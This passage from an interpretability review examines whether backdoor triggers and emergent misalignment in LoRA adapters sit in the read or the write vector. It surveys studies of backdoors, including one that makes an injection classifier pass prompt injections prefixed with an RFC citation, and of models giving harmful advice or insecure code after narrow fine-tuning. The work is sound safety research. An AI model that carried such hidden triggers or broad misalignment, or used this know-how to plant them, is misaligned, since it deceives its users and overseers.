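The two papers disagree about which statistics matter. Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues found that the overall size of BA was among the weakest single features, and they got better results from measures of how concentrated the update is in a few directions. Lelle found size more useful and rejects the idea that a backdoor appears as a few dominant directions. But one of Lelle's measures of concentration, the entropy of the singular values in the MLP matrices, scored 0.917, and its effect had the same direction as in the other paper. The payloads may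 explain part of the difference. An adapter that has to write "HACKED" needs an output that its ordinary task doesn't use, whereas Lelle's adapters only had to choose the wrong one of two labels they already produced.

Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues decoded the strongest output direction of BA into words and found the payload. In adapters with 5% poisoned training data, a token from the "HACK" family ranked about fifth on average. With 1%, it was usually missing from the top 20, as it was for benign adapters. To look for the trigger, one would instead decode the matching input directions of BA. These are the read directions that LoRAcle receives, but neither detector uses them.

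It's also unclear how well such statistics apply to other models. On Qwen2.5-7B, Lelle's best statistic scored only 0.65, because the random seed affected the weights more than the number of poisoned examples did. Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues had to train a separate classifier for each base model.

The weights that grow most also aren't necessarily the ones the backdoor depends on. In Lelle's backdoored adapters, the update to the MLP matrix gate_proj grew the most relative to clean adapters. Lelle then ran one backdoored model on triggered prompts and replaced the outputs of one type of matrix, in four neighbouring layers at a time, with outputs from a clean model. The backdoor originally succeeded on 73.3% of the prompts. The lowest success rate was 10.0% when replacing the outputs of gate_proj, 3.3% for the MLP's down_proj matrix, and 46.7% for the attention matrix v_proj. These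 results locate the backdoor mainly in the MLPs of the middle and later layers. Because the experiment replaces whole outputs, it can't separate the effects of A and B.

### Which inputs count as the trigger

A detector in A may respond to much more than the exact trigger. Lelle examined this with adapters that classify prompts as harmless or as injections, which are attempts to override a model's instructions. The backdoor makes the model label an injection harmless when the text "per RFC 8472 section 3.2" comes first. (RFCs are numbered documents that define internet standards.) The table shows how often other prefixes had the same effect, for adapters trained on different numbers of poisoned examples:

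| Prefix | 15 poisoned examples | 25 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The trained trigger | 25% | 100% | 100% |
| Another RFC with a section number | 16% | 92% | 96% |
| An RFC without a section number | 11% | 81% | 90% |
| Another authority with a section number | 8% | 20% | 17% |
| A section number alone | 4% | 3% | 5% |
| A random rare phrase | 3% | 3% | 3% |

The adapter had evidently learned to respond to "RFC" rather than to the full phrase or to technical citations in general. References to other standards, such as ISO 27001, had much less effect even when they had the same structure.

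The derivation for contrast examples predicts this. The training data contained the original injections without the prefix, so the adapter had to learn that the prefix mattered. But apparently no clean example contained a different RFC number, so nothing in training pushed the adapter to distinguish RFC 8472 from RFC 9110. The code adapters of De Schamphelaere and colleagues, whose training data did include near-misses, were much more specific.

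Without near-misses, the part of the trigger that the adapter learns can vary. In Llama 3.2 1B, the same RFC trigger produced a backdoor that responded to almost any prefix beginning with the lowercase word "per". The success rate was 90% for such prefixes and 5% for others. When Lelle used the trigger "system override authorized by admin token A7X" on Qwen2.5-1.5B, the adapter learned a combination of several words instead. The backdoor still worked after some changes in wording but did not respond to any other category of prefix.

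These differences affect how easily someone could read a trigger from A. For the RFC adapters, the activating text would probably mention RFCs, which is enough to find a prompt that sets off the backdoor even though the text doesn't give the number 8472. For the Llama adapter, the activating text might contain little more than the word "per", which is so common that a reader could easily overlook it.

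Fu and Gao found that backdoors were more specific in larger models. Their trigger was a short code comment at the end of an instruction, and they tested 20 different suffixes. The payload appeared on 60.4% of these prompts in the 0.5-billion-parameter model, 5.4% in the 3-billion model and 12.9% in the 7-billion model, although the exact trigger worked every time in all three. The models differed in precision as well as size, because the two larger ones ran at 4-bit and the smallest at 16-bit. In their 1.5-billion model, this change in precision alone raised the rate from 6.7% to 34.2%.

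Lelle's results don't show the same effect of model size. With 25 poisoned examples, the average success rate over 20 prefixes other than the trigger was 26.5% for the 1.5-billion-parameter model and 26.1% for the 7-billion-parameter model.

These rates don't measure A directly. The base model may represent all RFC references in nearly the same way, and an adapter that detects one would then respond to the others, however precise its A is. Lelle's backdoor also worked every time the trigger was in capitals or entirely in lowercase, even though changing the case changes the tokens. Recording Ax for each prefix and comparing it with the similarity of the incoming activations would show how much of the generalization comes from the adapter.

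## Rank-1 emergent misalignment: does the read vector select a context?

A backdoor's training data contains both prompts on which the model must misbehave and prompts on which it must not. The usual data for emergent misalignment contains only the first kind. Every medical question gets a harmful answer, or every coding request gets insecure code, and nothing penalizes the model for misbehaving elsewhere. A rank-1 adapter trained this way has a read vector, but that vector may not select for the topic.

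Turner and colleagues introduced adapters of this kind in 2025. They used a rank-1 adapter to show emergent misalignment and supplied five training datasets, including bad medical advice, risky financial advice and extreme sports, according to *An Emergent Mirage* (Rao, Gong and colleagues, 2026). Several of the experiments below adapt that setup. The standard test asks the model eight open-ended questions unrelated to the training topic, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. A judge model scores each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment and coherence, and an answer usually counts as misaligned if it scores below 30 for alignment and above 50 for coherence. In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) warn that the resulting rates depend on the small set of questions, the judge and the thresholds, so comparisons are safer within a study than between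 studies.

### What each possibility predicts

The read vector a might detect the narrow training context, such as medical questions. Alternatively, a might be active almost everywhere, in which case b alone carries the misalignment and the adapter amounts to a constant steering vector. For an adapter trained on bad medical advice, the predictions are:

| Measurement | If a detects medical questions | If a is active almost everywhere |
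|---|---|---|
| a·x on medical questions | Far from zero | Far from zero |
| a·x on unrelated questions | Close to zero | About the same as on medical questions |
| Behaviour when a·x is fixed at its medical average on every prompt | Misalignment spreads to unrelated questions | Little changes |

If an emergently misaligned model has only one adapter, that adapter's read vector cannot be perfectly selective. If a·x were zero at every token of a conversation about ruling the world, the fine-tuned model would answer exactly as the original does. So if it gives misaligned answers there, the adapter must be active somewhere in the conversation. How much larger a·x is on medical questions remains open. In a model with many adapters, some read vectors could be selective while others are not.

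The read vector could also respond to something that medical questions and the test questions share. Every training example shows an assistant answering a user, and the loss usually covers only the tokens of the answer. The derivation for gradient descent predicts that, without contrast examples, a moves towards the average activation at those tokens. It could then detect assistant answers in general. On a corpus of web pages, it might look selective even though it has nothing to do with medicine.

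A better comparison would therefore use assistant answers throughout: harmful medical answers, sound medical answers, and answers on other topics. The sound medical answers are needed because a might respond to harmful advice the model has already written, just as some backdoor read vectors respond to the payload. The comparison should also include the untrained a as a control.

None of the experiments below makes this comparison, though some of them narrow the possibilities.

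### What the replications measured

In a replication, students at Stanford University attached a single rank-1 adapter to the MLP matrix down_proj in layer 24 of Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct and trained it on bad medical advice. Each entry of the read vector a is a weight on one of the MLP's neurons, and the adapter writes b directly into the residual stream. Unlike in the backdoored adapters of De Schamphelaere and colleagues, no gate can block this write, so any selectivity inside the adapter has to come from a·x.

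The students did not record a·x, but one of their tests shows that the adapter affects the model outside medical conversations. They gave the model a question about historical dinner guests and the opening words of an answer, then measured the probability of each possible next name. The adapter raised the probability of "Leonardo" from 5% to 13%, and the total probability of a list of dictators' names from almost zero to 0.23%. Since the adapter was the only change to the model, a·x must have been large enough to change these probabilities even though the conversation had no medical content.

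Another of their tests suggests that behaviour is a poor gauge of a·x. They multiplied b by five, which has the same effect as multiplying a·x by five at every token. The misalignment rate rose only from 10.2% to 15.2%, while average coherence fell from 93 to 68, and incoherent answers don't count as misaligned. Even a fivefold difference in a·x between two topics might therefore be hard to see in misalignment rates.

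In their main experiment, the students tried to reverse the misalignment by self-distillation, in which a model trains on its own unfiltered answers. After ten rounds, the misalignment rate, measured with the write vector b multiplied by five, had fallen from 17.5% to 13.5%. The vector had rotated by 14° and kept about the same length. Three random rotations of b by the same angle gave rates between 16.5% and 17.5%, so the students concluded that recovery depends on the direction of the rotation.

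The evidence for this conclusion is weak. Each rate comes from 400 answers, and a gap of four points would arise by chance about one time in eight, although average alignment and coherence also improved. A random rotation of 14° keeps 97% of the original write direction, so it would be unlikely to remove much misalignment. More importantly for the read vector, self-distillation continued to train the whole adapter, whereas the random rotations changed only b. The students reported how far b turned but not how far a did. Testing the new b with the old a would show whether the change in b was enough on its own.

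Rao and colleagues did track both vectors. They trained a rank-1 adapter for the same base model on risky financial advice, then on safe advice, then on risky advice again. If v is either vector and t the training step, they computed the cosine between

v(t+5) − v(t) and v(t−5) − v(t).

The cosine is −1 if the vector keeps moving in a straight line, +1 if it turns back on itself, and near zero if the two movements are unrelated. For both A and B, the cosine rose and fell in irregular waves, which grew in the later phases whether the model was becoming more or less aligned. Rao and colleagues concluded that this measure does not reliably indicate when misalignment begins.

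The result doesn't show what the read vector responds to, because the cosines would be the same whether it turned steadily into a detector of financial questions or into a vector that is active everywhere. The negative result is also weaker than it looks, because the discussion compares a spike in the rank-1 adapter at about step 200 with misalignment rates from a model with rank-32 adapters on all target modules.

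In Rao and colleagues' behavioural experiments, 40 safe examples seemed to remove the misalignment when the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones, and further risky training didn't bring it back. Once they matched the lengths, the model became misaligned again when they retrained it on risky advice. Anyone comparing a·x on good and bad answers would also need to match their lengths, so that this superficial difference doesn't mislead them.

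### The dispute over the write vector

According to Masiak and colleagues, Turner and colleagues associated a rotation of the write vector b during training with the onset of emergent misalignment. Isayama and colleagues (2026) then found the same rotation when training on benign data, so Masiak and colleagues concluded that the training dynamics of a rank-1 adapter are not diagnostic.

The gradient formulas suggest why b would rotate on benign data. The first direction of b depends on the random initial read vector, while later updates move b towards the output changes that lower the loss most consistently. These directions usually differ, so b can turn early in training regardless of what the model is learning.

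The Stanford replication also found a rotation, but the misalignment came later. The gradient was largest at step 142, about when b was turning fastest, while the misalignment rate rose mainly between steps 300 and 600. The students suggest that the rotation sets b's direction and that b then has to grow before the misalignment shows. This fits the result on benign data, because the rotation could be a normal part of training that matters for misalignment only because of the direction b ends up with.

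The dispute is about b, and neither side's result, as Masiak and colleagues describe it, is evidence about whether a selects a context. But the two vectors affect each other, because rotating b changes which tokens influence the updates to a. Recording a·x on medical and unrelated answers before and after the rotation would show whether a becomes more selective at that point.

### Misalignment without a read vector

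A constant steering vector has no read vector, so it can be used to test whether broad misalignment needs one. In *One-shot steering vectors cause emergent misalignment, too*, Dunefsky (2025) optimized each steering vector on a single example. Each vector made Qwen2.5-Coder-14B-Instruct continue a web-server program with harmful code, such as a command that deletes all files. Dunefsky then added the vector, along with a second one that suppresses refusals, while the model answered the standard questions.

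The model gave misaligned answers to questions unrelated to code. Dunefsky asked it what it would do as ruler of the world, and with one of the vectors added, 27 of 100 answers contained the string "surveil". None did with only the refusal-suppressing vector or with no vector. Adding a fixed vector is therefore enough to cause broad misalignment, and no part of the model has to detect code first, although a trained adapter could still work differently.

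With one vector and one question, Dunefsky also found that applying the vector at moderate strengths produced general misalignment, such as talk of suppressing dissent, while high strengths produced code and talk of hacking. Dunefsky suggests, as a very speculative explanation, that a weak vector has to fit the context of the question, whereas a strong one overrides it.

If adapters behave the same way, a·x could affect both the kind and the amount of misbehaviour. A read vector that is moderately active on ordinary questions and strongly active on code would then produce general misalignment in the first case and insecure code in the second. Such an adapter would be partly selective even though its misalignment is broad.

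In another experiment, described in a forum post, the experimenters attached adapters of rank 4 or 32 to a single layer of Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct and trained them on insecure code. Emergent misalignment was strong when the adapter was at layer 21 or 41, moderate at layer 31 and almost absent at layer 51. The experimenters then recorded how each rank-32 adapter changed the activations on an unrelated task, averaged the more consistent changes into one vector, and added that vector to the original model.

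Steering with the average vector reproduced part of the effect, but only after the vector was multiplied by 20 to 150, depending on the layer. At similar levels of misalignment, the steered model was also less coherent than the fine-tuned one. A rank-32 adapter can write in many directions, so a single vector may leave some of them out. The adapters may also have been much less active on the unrelated task than on the test questions, which would make the average vector too small. Comparing the size of the adapters' output on the two sets of text would test this and indirectly measure selectivity.

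Bozoukov, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs*, studied a related behaviour, whether a model can describe what its fine-tuning taught it. They trained a rank-1 adapter on insecure code, again at the MLP's down_proj matrix in one layer, and asked the model questions such as whether it writes secure or insecure code. They scored the share of answers that correctly reported the insecure coding:

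| Change to Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct | Correct self-reports |
|---|---|
| Rank-1 adapter in the best single layer | 0.85 |
| Rank-32 adapters in all layers | 0.82 |
| Constant vector extracted from adapter-induced changes | 0.76 |
| Constant vector optimized directly | 0.87 |

So constant vectors do about as well as the adapter, and this result extends an earlier finding by Wang and colleagues on other tasks. But these scores measure self-report rather than broad misalignment, since a model could admit to writing insecure code and still answer every other question well. The questions are also about code, so they don't test whether the adapter is active outside its training domain.

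The extracted vector is also not a clean test of a·x. For a rank-1 adapter, the main direction of the changes at its own output should be b, up to sign. Bozoukov and colleagues compared both vectors with the write vector of another adapter, trained on risky economic decisions. The cosine was 0.02 for the insecure-code adapter's b and −0.27 for the extracted vector, so the two can't be the same direction, even up to sign. The 0.76 therefore doesn't show what would happen if one kept b and replaced a·x with a constant.

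*What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) compared full activations before and after narrow fine-tuning, and found moderate to high similarity between the changes on training prompts and those on evaluation prompts. This also counts against the idea that the learned change is confined to the training topic. For a single rank-1 adapter, however, only the size of the change at its output would show whether a is selective.

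Zhang and colleagues also found that a model's activations on the evaluation questions before fine-tuning could predict how aligned its answers would be afterwards. Uneven misalignment across questions is therefore not good evidence that the read vector is selective, because the original model already represents the questions differently and may respond differently to the same change to its activations.

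### Misalignment that appears only in one context

A read vector is most likely to select a context when the training examples are harmful only in that context. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) created such data by mixing harmful and benign examples. In one experiment, they fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on recipes in which all fish dishes contained a poisonous ingredient and all other dishes were safe.

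With 20% poisonous recipes in its fine-tuning data, GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers to the standard questions. When Dubiński and colleagues changed "I feel bored on a road trip" to "I feel bored on a fishing trip", 8.7% of the answers were misaligned. The rate was 4.3% for a question about making quick money in the maritime industry and 1.4% for one about choosing guests for a seafood dinner. The misalignment extended well beyond recipes but still depended on the prompt being related to the sea.

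They also mixed insecure code with ordinary helpful conversations. Even when 90% of the examples were insecure code, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to less than 0.4% of the standard questions, but the rate was 25.0% when a system prompt asked for the answer as a Python string. With only 20% insecure code, the same system prompt still produced a rate of 22.3%. Models trained on insecure code and then on 10,000 benign examples also remained misaligned on prompts with code-related cues.

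In both mixes, the benign examples provide a contrast. The fish recipes should make the condition especially easy to read, because the two groups differ mainly in one feature. A rank-1 adapter trained on them might well have a read vector that detects fish or the sea. In the code mix, the two groups differ in topic, format and style, and the read vector could pick up any of these. However, Dubiński and colleagues measured only behaviour. OpenAI does not release the weights of GPT-4o or GPT-4.1, but the effect also appeared in DeepSeek-V3.1, whose weights are public.

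Saxena (2026), in *Semantic Containment as a Fundamental Property of Emergent Misalignment*, asked whether contrast examples are necessary at all. The training data contained only harmful answers, each between a start tag and an end tag, and each prompt ended with an instruction to use those tags. Saxena then tested the models on the standard questions with and without that instruction:

| Model | Trigger | Medical advice | Financial advice | Extreme sports |
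|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 14B | Absent | 0.0% | 16.25% | 2.50% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | Present | 22.8% | 40.00% | 25.00% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Absent | 0.2% | 13.75% | 1.25% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Present | 13.0% | 21.25% | 8.75% |
| Gemma 3 12B | Absent | 1.0% | 6.25% | 2.50% |
| Gemma 3 12B | Present | 12.2% | 32.50% | 26.25% |

For medical advice, the misalignment almost disappeared without the instruction, whereas models trained on harmful medical data without a trigger had rates of 9.5% to 23.5%. Adding benign medical answers without tags made little difference; the rates were 0.2% to 0.5% without the trigger and 11.8% to 21.8% with it. The financial models' misalignment depended much less on the trigger, which Saxena attributes to the overlap between financial concepts and general knowledge. All the financial and sports figures are multiples of 1.25%, which suggests that each rate comes from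 only 80 answers, so small differences among them mean little.

The medical results contradict the prediction that training without contrast examples produces an adapter that is active everywhere. This may be because the tags recur in every example while the medical content varies, so updates accumulate at the tags. If the tags soon become enough to produce the harmful answers, the loss falls and little training pressure remains to produce them without tags. The model's own opening tag may also matter, since it precedes every harmful answer in training and a model that hasn't received the instruction probably won't write it. Inserting the tag at the start of an answer, without the instruction, would separate the tag's effect from the instruction's.

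Saxena also tried different wordings of the trigger. For Qwen, the original instruction gave a rate of 21.8%, and two rewordings gave 11.2% and 10.0%. In another model, trained to misbehave after an instruction to begin with "it looks like a duck", the rate was 17.5% with the original phrase and 23.8% with "it quacks like a duck". Saxena takes this as evidence that the models respond to meaning rather than exact wording, unlike classical backdoors. But both rewordings of the first instruction still name the two tags, and all the variants of the second contain the word "duck". Lelle's ordinary backdoors also generalized to related triggers, so the difference is less clear than Saxena suggests.

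These experiments used rank-32 adapters on every weight matrix and measured only behaviour. They show that misalignment can depend on a trigger without contrast examples, but they don't show whether the condition is in A. Repeating the medical experiment with one rank-1 adapter would give a read vector to examine, and the obvious first step would be to measure a·x at the tags.

### Does a higher rank make the misalignment narrower?

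A rank-1 adapter may produce broad misalignment because it lacks the capacity to learn anything narrower. Drake and Eberstadt (2026), in *Transplanting, Inverting, and Preventing a Misalignment Persona*, tested this by training Qwen2.5-32B on insecure code with adapters of different ranks:

| Rank | Misaligned answers | Misaligned share of coherent prose answers | Insecure code |
|---|---|---|---|
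| 1 | 10.4% | 15.8% | 1.4% |
| 8 | 7.4% | 10.9% | 3.2% |
| 32 | 5.1% | 6.6% | 1.4% |
| 64 | 1.3% | 3.1% | 5.4% |

Broad misalignment fell steadily as the rank rose, while the rate of insecure code rose unevenly. The second column of percentages excludes answers written as code, so the fall isn't just a result of higher-rank models answering more questions with code. With full fine-tuning, broad misalignment was only 0.3%.

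Drake and Eberstadt explain this with a "persona direction", a direction in the model's activations that separates misaligned answers from aligned ones. In their view, a low-rank adapter can't build a specialized solution for insecure code, so it strengthens a general tendency to misbehave that the model already has. The average change in activations had a cosine of +0.17 with this direction at rank 1, +0.05 at rank 64 and −0.10 after full fine-tuning. They did not examine what the down-projections respond to. Their rank-1 model has a rank-1 adapter on every linear layer, so it has hundreds of read vectors.

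The pattern depends on the model and the data. In the 7-billion- and 14-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5, misalignment stayed at or below about 2% at every rank. Full fine-tuning of the 32-billion-parameter version on bad medical advice made about 22% of its answers misaligned, so more capacity doesn't always produce narrower behaviour.

Cundy (2025), in *Why does training on insecure code make models broadly misaligned?*, found a different relationship with rank after training Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct on insecure code at 18 ranks from 2 to 512, with three random seeds each. Misalignment rose until about rank 50 and then fell. The single-layer experiment on the same model also found more misalignment at rank 32 than at rank 4. But Cundy's rates were only about 2%, and most of the effect came from two of the eight questions. The runs above rank 192 also used 4-bit weights, which could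 affect the comparison.

The two studies agree only that misalignment was lower at the highest ranks than at its peak. Even if that holds more widely, it doesn't mean A becomes more selective as rank increases. A higher rank also gives B more output directions, which the adapter could use to change code while having little effect on other answers. The behaviour would then be narrower even if the adapter were equally active on every topic.

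Low capacity does not force a read vector to be active everywhere, since the rank-1 backdoors of De Schamphelaere and colleagues were selective. However, their training data contained contrast examples, and the insecure-code data contains none. To separate the effect of capacity from that of the training data, one could train a single rank-1 adapter on insecure code, with and without ordinary conversations mixed in, and compare a·x on code with a·x on everything else.

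## Backdoors whose condition is supplied by the base model

Contrast examples require the whole model to behave conditionally, but they don't require the read vector to detect the trigger. The adapter can write the same output on every prompt if later layers turn that output into the payload only when the trigger is present. *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* (Wang, Engels et al., 2025) reports a backdoor of this kind that has no read vector.

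### Adapters that write along one line

In out-of-context reasoning, a model uses something that its fine-tuning data implied but never stated. For example, a model trained to pick the riskier of two options may later describe itself as a risk-taker. Wang and colleagues studied four such tasks in Gemma 3 12B. The model learned to choose risky (or safe) options, choose risky ones only after a trigger, identify a city from its distance and direction to other cities, or identify a function from its inputs and outputs.

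They attached rank-64 adapters either to the MLPs in every layer or to the MLP matrix down_proj in a single layer. On the tasks without a backdoor, adapting the best single layer worked at least as well as adapting every layer. The best layer was 22 for risky and safe choices, 15 for the city Tokyo and 2 for the function 3x + 2.

For each single-layer adapter, they recorded the vectors that it added at the last 20 tokens of a training example and the last 20 tokens of an unrelated passage about Nelson's pursuit of the French and Spanish fleet. Almost every pair of these 40 vectors had a cosine close to 1 or −1. A rank-64 adapter can write in 64 independent directions, so the result means that, on these tokens, the adapter behaved much like a rank-1 adapter. If u is the shared direction, with length 1, the adapter's output is roughly proportional to

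(AᵀBᵀu · x) u,

and AᵀBᵀu acts as its read vector.

The cosines don't show what this effective read vector detects, because they don't depend on the size of each added vector, and their absolute values don't depend on its sign either. An adapter that added a vector a hundred times as large at one token as at the next would give the same result, so the added vectors can all lie along one line without being constant.

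Wang and colleagues tested more directly whether the adapter's effect is constant by replacing the adapter with a fixed vector. They took its direction from the vectors the adapter had added, and its length from the average size of those vectors along that direction. On the function task, these fixed vectors matched the adapter in early layers, but their results varied more and they generalized less well. Vectors trained from scratch did at least as well as the adapters on all the tasks without a backdoor, and Bozoukov and colleagues later found a similar result for self-reports about insecure code.

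For the city and function tasks, Wang and colleagues added the trained vector only at the tokens of a codename, such as "City 12345", whereas an adapter would have to detect those tokens itself. In the two risk tasks, they added the vector at the last token before the answer, whatever the prompt contained.

### A fixed vector that implements a backdoor

In the backdoor task, the model must choose the risky option when the trigger is present and the safe option otherwise. A fixed vector contains no information about whether the trigger is present. Yet with such a vector at the last token, the model reached an accuracy of about 1.0 on held-out backdoor examples, as it did with the LoRA adapter.

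The result is interesting because the model behaves safely without the trigger. Accuracy on triggered examples alone would not be surprising, since a vector that always pushed the model towards risk would also score 1.0 on them. The paper describes the learned behaviour as conditional but gives no separate accuracy for clean prompts.

The experiment shows that a backdoor can work without a selective read vector. It doesn't show that trained adapters usually work this way. Wang and colleagues left the adapter trained on the same task out of their comparison of cosines, so the experiment doesn't show whether even that adapter worked this way.

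Neither the adapter nor the vector taught the model to report its backdoor. With either one, the model did worse on questions about whether it had a backdoor than it had before fine-tuning. *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports* (2026) cites the paper as showing that self-awareness weakens when a behaviour depends on a trigger. That seems too strong, because an earlier study by Betley and colleagues had obtained better self-reports on this task. The failure may instead come from the model or the training set-up. Because the adapter failed too, the experiment can't show whether a fixed vector is worse than an adapter at producing self-reports.

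### How a constant addition becomes conditional

Wang and colleagues propose an explanation based on attention. When the model processes the last token, each attention head computes a query from that token and compares it with a key at every earlier token. The better a key matches the query, the more of that token's value vector the head includes in its output. Suppose the value vector at the trigger happens to point towards risky behaviour. The added vector could then change the last token's query so that it matches the trigger's key. With the trigger present, the head's output would then push the model towards risk. On a clean prompt, no key matches the change in the query, so the change would not produce this push.

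Luo, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik (2026), in *Don't Lose Focus*, work out the arithmetic for a vector r added directly to a query. The score of token j, whose key is kⱼ, changes by

r·kⱼ / √d′,

where d′ is the width of the head. Only differences between tokens matter, because attention weights don't change when every score rises by the same amount. For example, imagine a head that attends equally to 100 tokens, one of which is the trigger. If r raises the trigger's score by 5 and leaves the other scores alone, the trigger's share of the attention goes from 1% to 60%. On a clean prompt, the same r has no effect. In the backdoor experiment the vector passes through normalization and other layers before it affects a query, so the formula is only approximate there.

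To test this explanation, Wang and colleagues ran the model with the vector added but replaced the last token's queries with those of the original model, from some layer through the final one. When they replaced the queries in every layer, the trigger stopped working, which they call preliminary evidence.

The model has to find the risky option before it can choose it, so the last token probably needs to attend to the text of both options. Restoring the original queries might therefore block any push towards risk, conditional or not. A useful control would be to restore the original queries for a vector trained to make the model choose risky options on every prompt. If that vector also stopped working, we would learn little from the result about how the model detects the trigger.

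A simpler possibility is that the trigger already makes the original model slightly more inclined to choose the risky option. Suppose the risky answer leads by 2 points on the model's output scores with the trigger and by 1 point without it. A vector that lowers this lead by 1.5 on every prompt leaves it at +0.5 with the trigger and −0.5 without it, so the model takes the risk only when the trigger is present. The vector doesn't need to redirect attention. Comparing how far the vector shifts the scores with and without the trigger would help to distinguish the two explanations, though in both the original model supplies the condition.

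Some steering vectors work mostly without redirecting attention. Cheng, Wiegreffe and Manocha (2026), in *What Drives Representation Steering?*, studied vectors that make three models refuse requests or stop refusing them. Freezing all the attention weights at their unsteered values weakened the steering by only 8.83% on average, while freezing the value vectors weakened it by 64%. A refusal vector pushes every prompt the same way, so picking out a particular token matters less than it does for a backdoor. Still, the result means the attention explanation needs separate evidence for each backdoor.

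### What this means for the read vector

A conditional behaviour therefore doesn't imply that A is selective for the trigger. A rank-1 adapter could act like the fixed vector if its A responded to whatever always comes just before an answer, such as the marker that opens the assistant's turn. Its activating text would then be about the start of answers and wouldn't mention the trigger. Contrast examples wouldn't correct this if the adapter caused no errors on clean prompts.

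An investigator might still learn from such an adapter's write vector what the backdoor does, without learning what triggers it. For the model that Wang and colleagues trained to choose safe options, the vocabulary items closest to the extracted vector included "cautious" and "lowering". For the Tokyo adapter, however, the closest items were meaningless.

The read vector's required selectivity also depends on where the adapter is inserted. Adding a constant vector to the queries can redirect attention, as above, but *DISCO* (2025) proves that adding one vector to all of a head's keys leaves its attention weights unchanged. In models that rotate keys according to their position, such an addition can favour nearer or more distant tokens, but it still can't favour a particular word. So if an adapter on the key matrix works by drawing attention to the trigger, its a·x must differ between the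 trigger and other tokens. A read vector with a nearly constant a·x is therefore plausible for a backdoor in the query matrix, but much less so for one in the key matrix.

### An adapter can only read what is already there

The adapter activation a·x depends only on x, so no read vector a can respond to the trigger unless the trigger affects the activation x at that layer and token. The base model or an earlier adapter must therefore have already represented the trigger there.

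This is easy when the trigger is one word and the adapter reads at that word. If the trigger is longer, or the adapter reads at a later token, attention has to gather the information at the position where the adapter reads. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (Kulumba, Antoun and colleagues, 2026) traces this process in Gaperon-8B, a model whose developers planted a harmless backdoor during pre-training. Three Latin words (nine tokens) make the model switch from English to French.

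Kulumba and colleagues replaced the trigger's embeddings with noise and then restored the correct activations at chosen places. Restoring them at all nine tokens recovered nearly the whole effect from the first layer on. Restoring only the last token's activation did little in the first layers and much more after layers 3 to 7, where attention heads gather information about the trigger into that token. No single head contributed more than about 3%. A read vector at the last token would therefore have little to detect in layer 1 but a lot in layer 10. Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues (2026) found in *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* that the trigger's representation forms between 7.5% and 25% of the way through the network in three sizes of the same model family.

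The base model's representation may also be less exact than the trigger. Four of the five other orders of the three Latin words worked at least 96% of the time, compared with 98.9% for the original order. The fifth, the full reversal, worked 69.8% of the time. A read vector that detected this representation would mostly detect that the three words had occurred, and the text that activated it might not reveal their order.

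These models learned the trigger in pre-training, when all their weights were trainable, so their attention heads could learn to combine its tokens. An adapter at a single site depends on heads that were never trained on its trigger, and an unfamiliar phrase may have a weaker representation at later tokens.

In a model with many adapters, an early adapter can supply a signal that the base model doesn't. Masiak and colleagues point out that adapters on the attention and MLP output matrices write directly to the residual stream, while the others influence it through the base model's frozen computations. If a later adapter's read vector responds to the early adapter's signal, it could look meaningless in the base model, where that signal doesn't exist.

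Even a signal that identifies the trigger perfectly may not control the behaviour. In *LLM Forensics*, Antoun, Kulumba and colleagues (2026) trained two designs of sparse autoencoder on Gaperon-8B. At layer 15, with extra triggered text in the training data, both designs produced features that perfectly separated prompts with the French trigger from other text. Removing the selected features lowered the rate of French output by up to 79 percentage points with one design, but by at most 6 with the other.

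### Attention heads in backdoors trained with LoRA

Several studies have looked for the attention heads that fine-tuned backdoors depend on. Masiak and colleagues report that in 2025 Yu and colleagues traced LoRA-trained backdoors and found that removing about 3% of heads lowered the attack's success rate by more than 90% in the best case. The effect was inconsistent and did not carry over to other types of backdoor, and the study did not measure damage to the rest of the model.

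A later method finds the components by optimization. Yu, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *SafeSeek*, used rank-16 adapters to give Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct a backdoor that makes it refuse any request beginning with "Servius Astrumando Harmoniastra". They then trained a mask that switches components off, with the aim of removing the backdoor and leaving other behaviour alone:

| Components removed | Attack success, familiar data | Attack success, new data | Score on GSM8K (mathematics) |
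|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% | 72.5% |
| 3.61% of heads | 6.6% | 14.4% | 72.9% |
| 0.42% of neurons | 0.0% | 0.4% | 72.0% |
| 1.37% of heads and 0.59% of neurons | 0.8% | 1.6% | 65.1% |

The 3.61% is 37 of the model's 1,024 heads. This is good evidence that the backdoor needs some of those heads, but not that the model uses them to detect the trigger. Removing a head removes both its original weights and the adapter's changes to them, and it would stop the backdoor equally well if the head only helped to write the refusal. The "neurons" don't show where the model detects the trigger either, because Yu and colleagues use the word for the outputs of attention matrices as well as those of the MLP.

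The heads that a backdoor depends on may be ones that produce the payload. Lasnier and colleagues compared the ten heads most affected by a trigger with the ten that matter most for ordinary French or German. Between three and six heads were in both groups, compared with almost none expected by chance. A refusal backdoor may likewise use the heads that the model needs for ordinary refusals. The general benchmarks in *SafeSeek* test mathematics, knowledge and common sense, so they would not detect the loss of those heads.

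*Backdoor Collapse* (2025) isolates the role of attention better because it makes a head attend equally to all earlier tokens instead of removing it. The head loses its selectivity but still passes information along. Doing this to individual heads in the layers most important to the backdoor reduced attack success by 38.2% to 60.2%, depending on the trigger. The backdoors evidently need selective attention, though a head may be attending to the subject of the request rather than the trigger.

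Attention may also matter less in other backdoors. Lelle's replacement experiments, for instance, suggested that the backdoor depended mainly on the MLPs. None of these studies compares a·x on triggered and clean prompts, so a backdoor that depends on attention heads could still have a read vector that detects its trigger.

### Telling the possible locations apart

The selection condition could be in the read vector, in an MLP gate such as the one in the 48 rank-1 backdoors, in attention after the adapter, or in an earlier adapter. Each possibility calls for a different intervention on triggered prompts:

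| Possible location | Intervention | Result if the condition is there |
|---|---|---|
| Read vector | Hold a·x at its average for clean prompts | The payload disappears |
| Base model's MLP gate | Keep a·x, but multiply b by the gate values from a matching clean prompt | The payload disappears |
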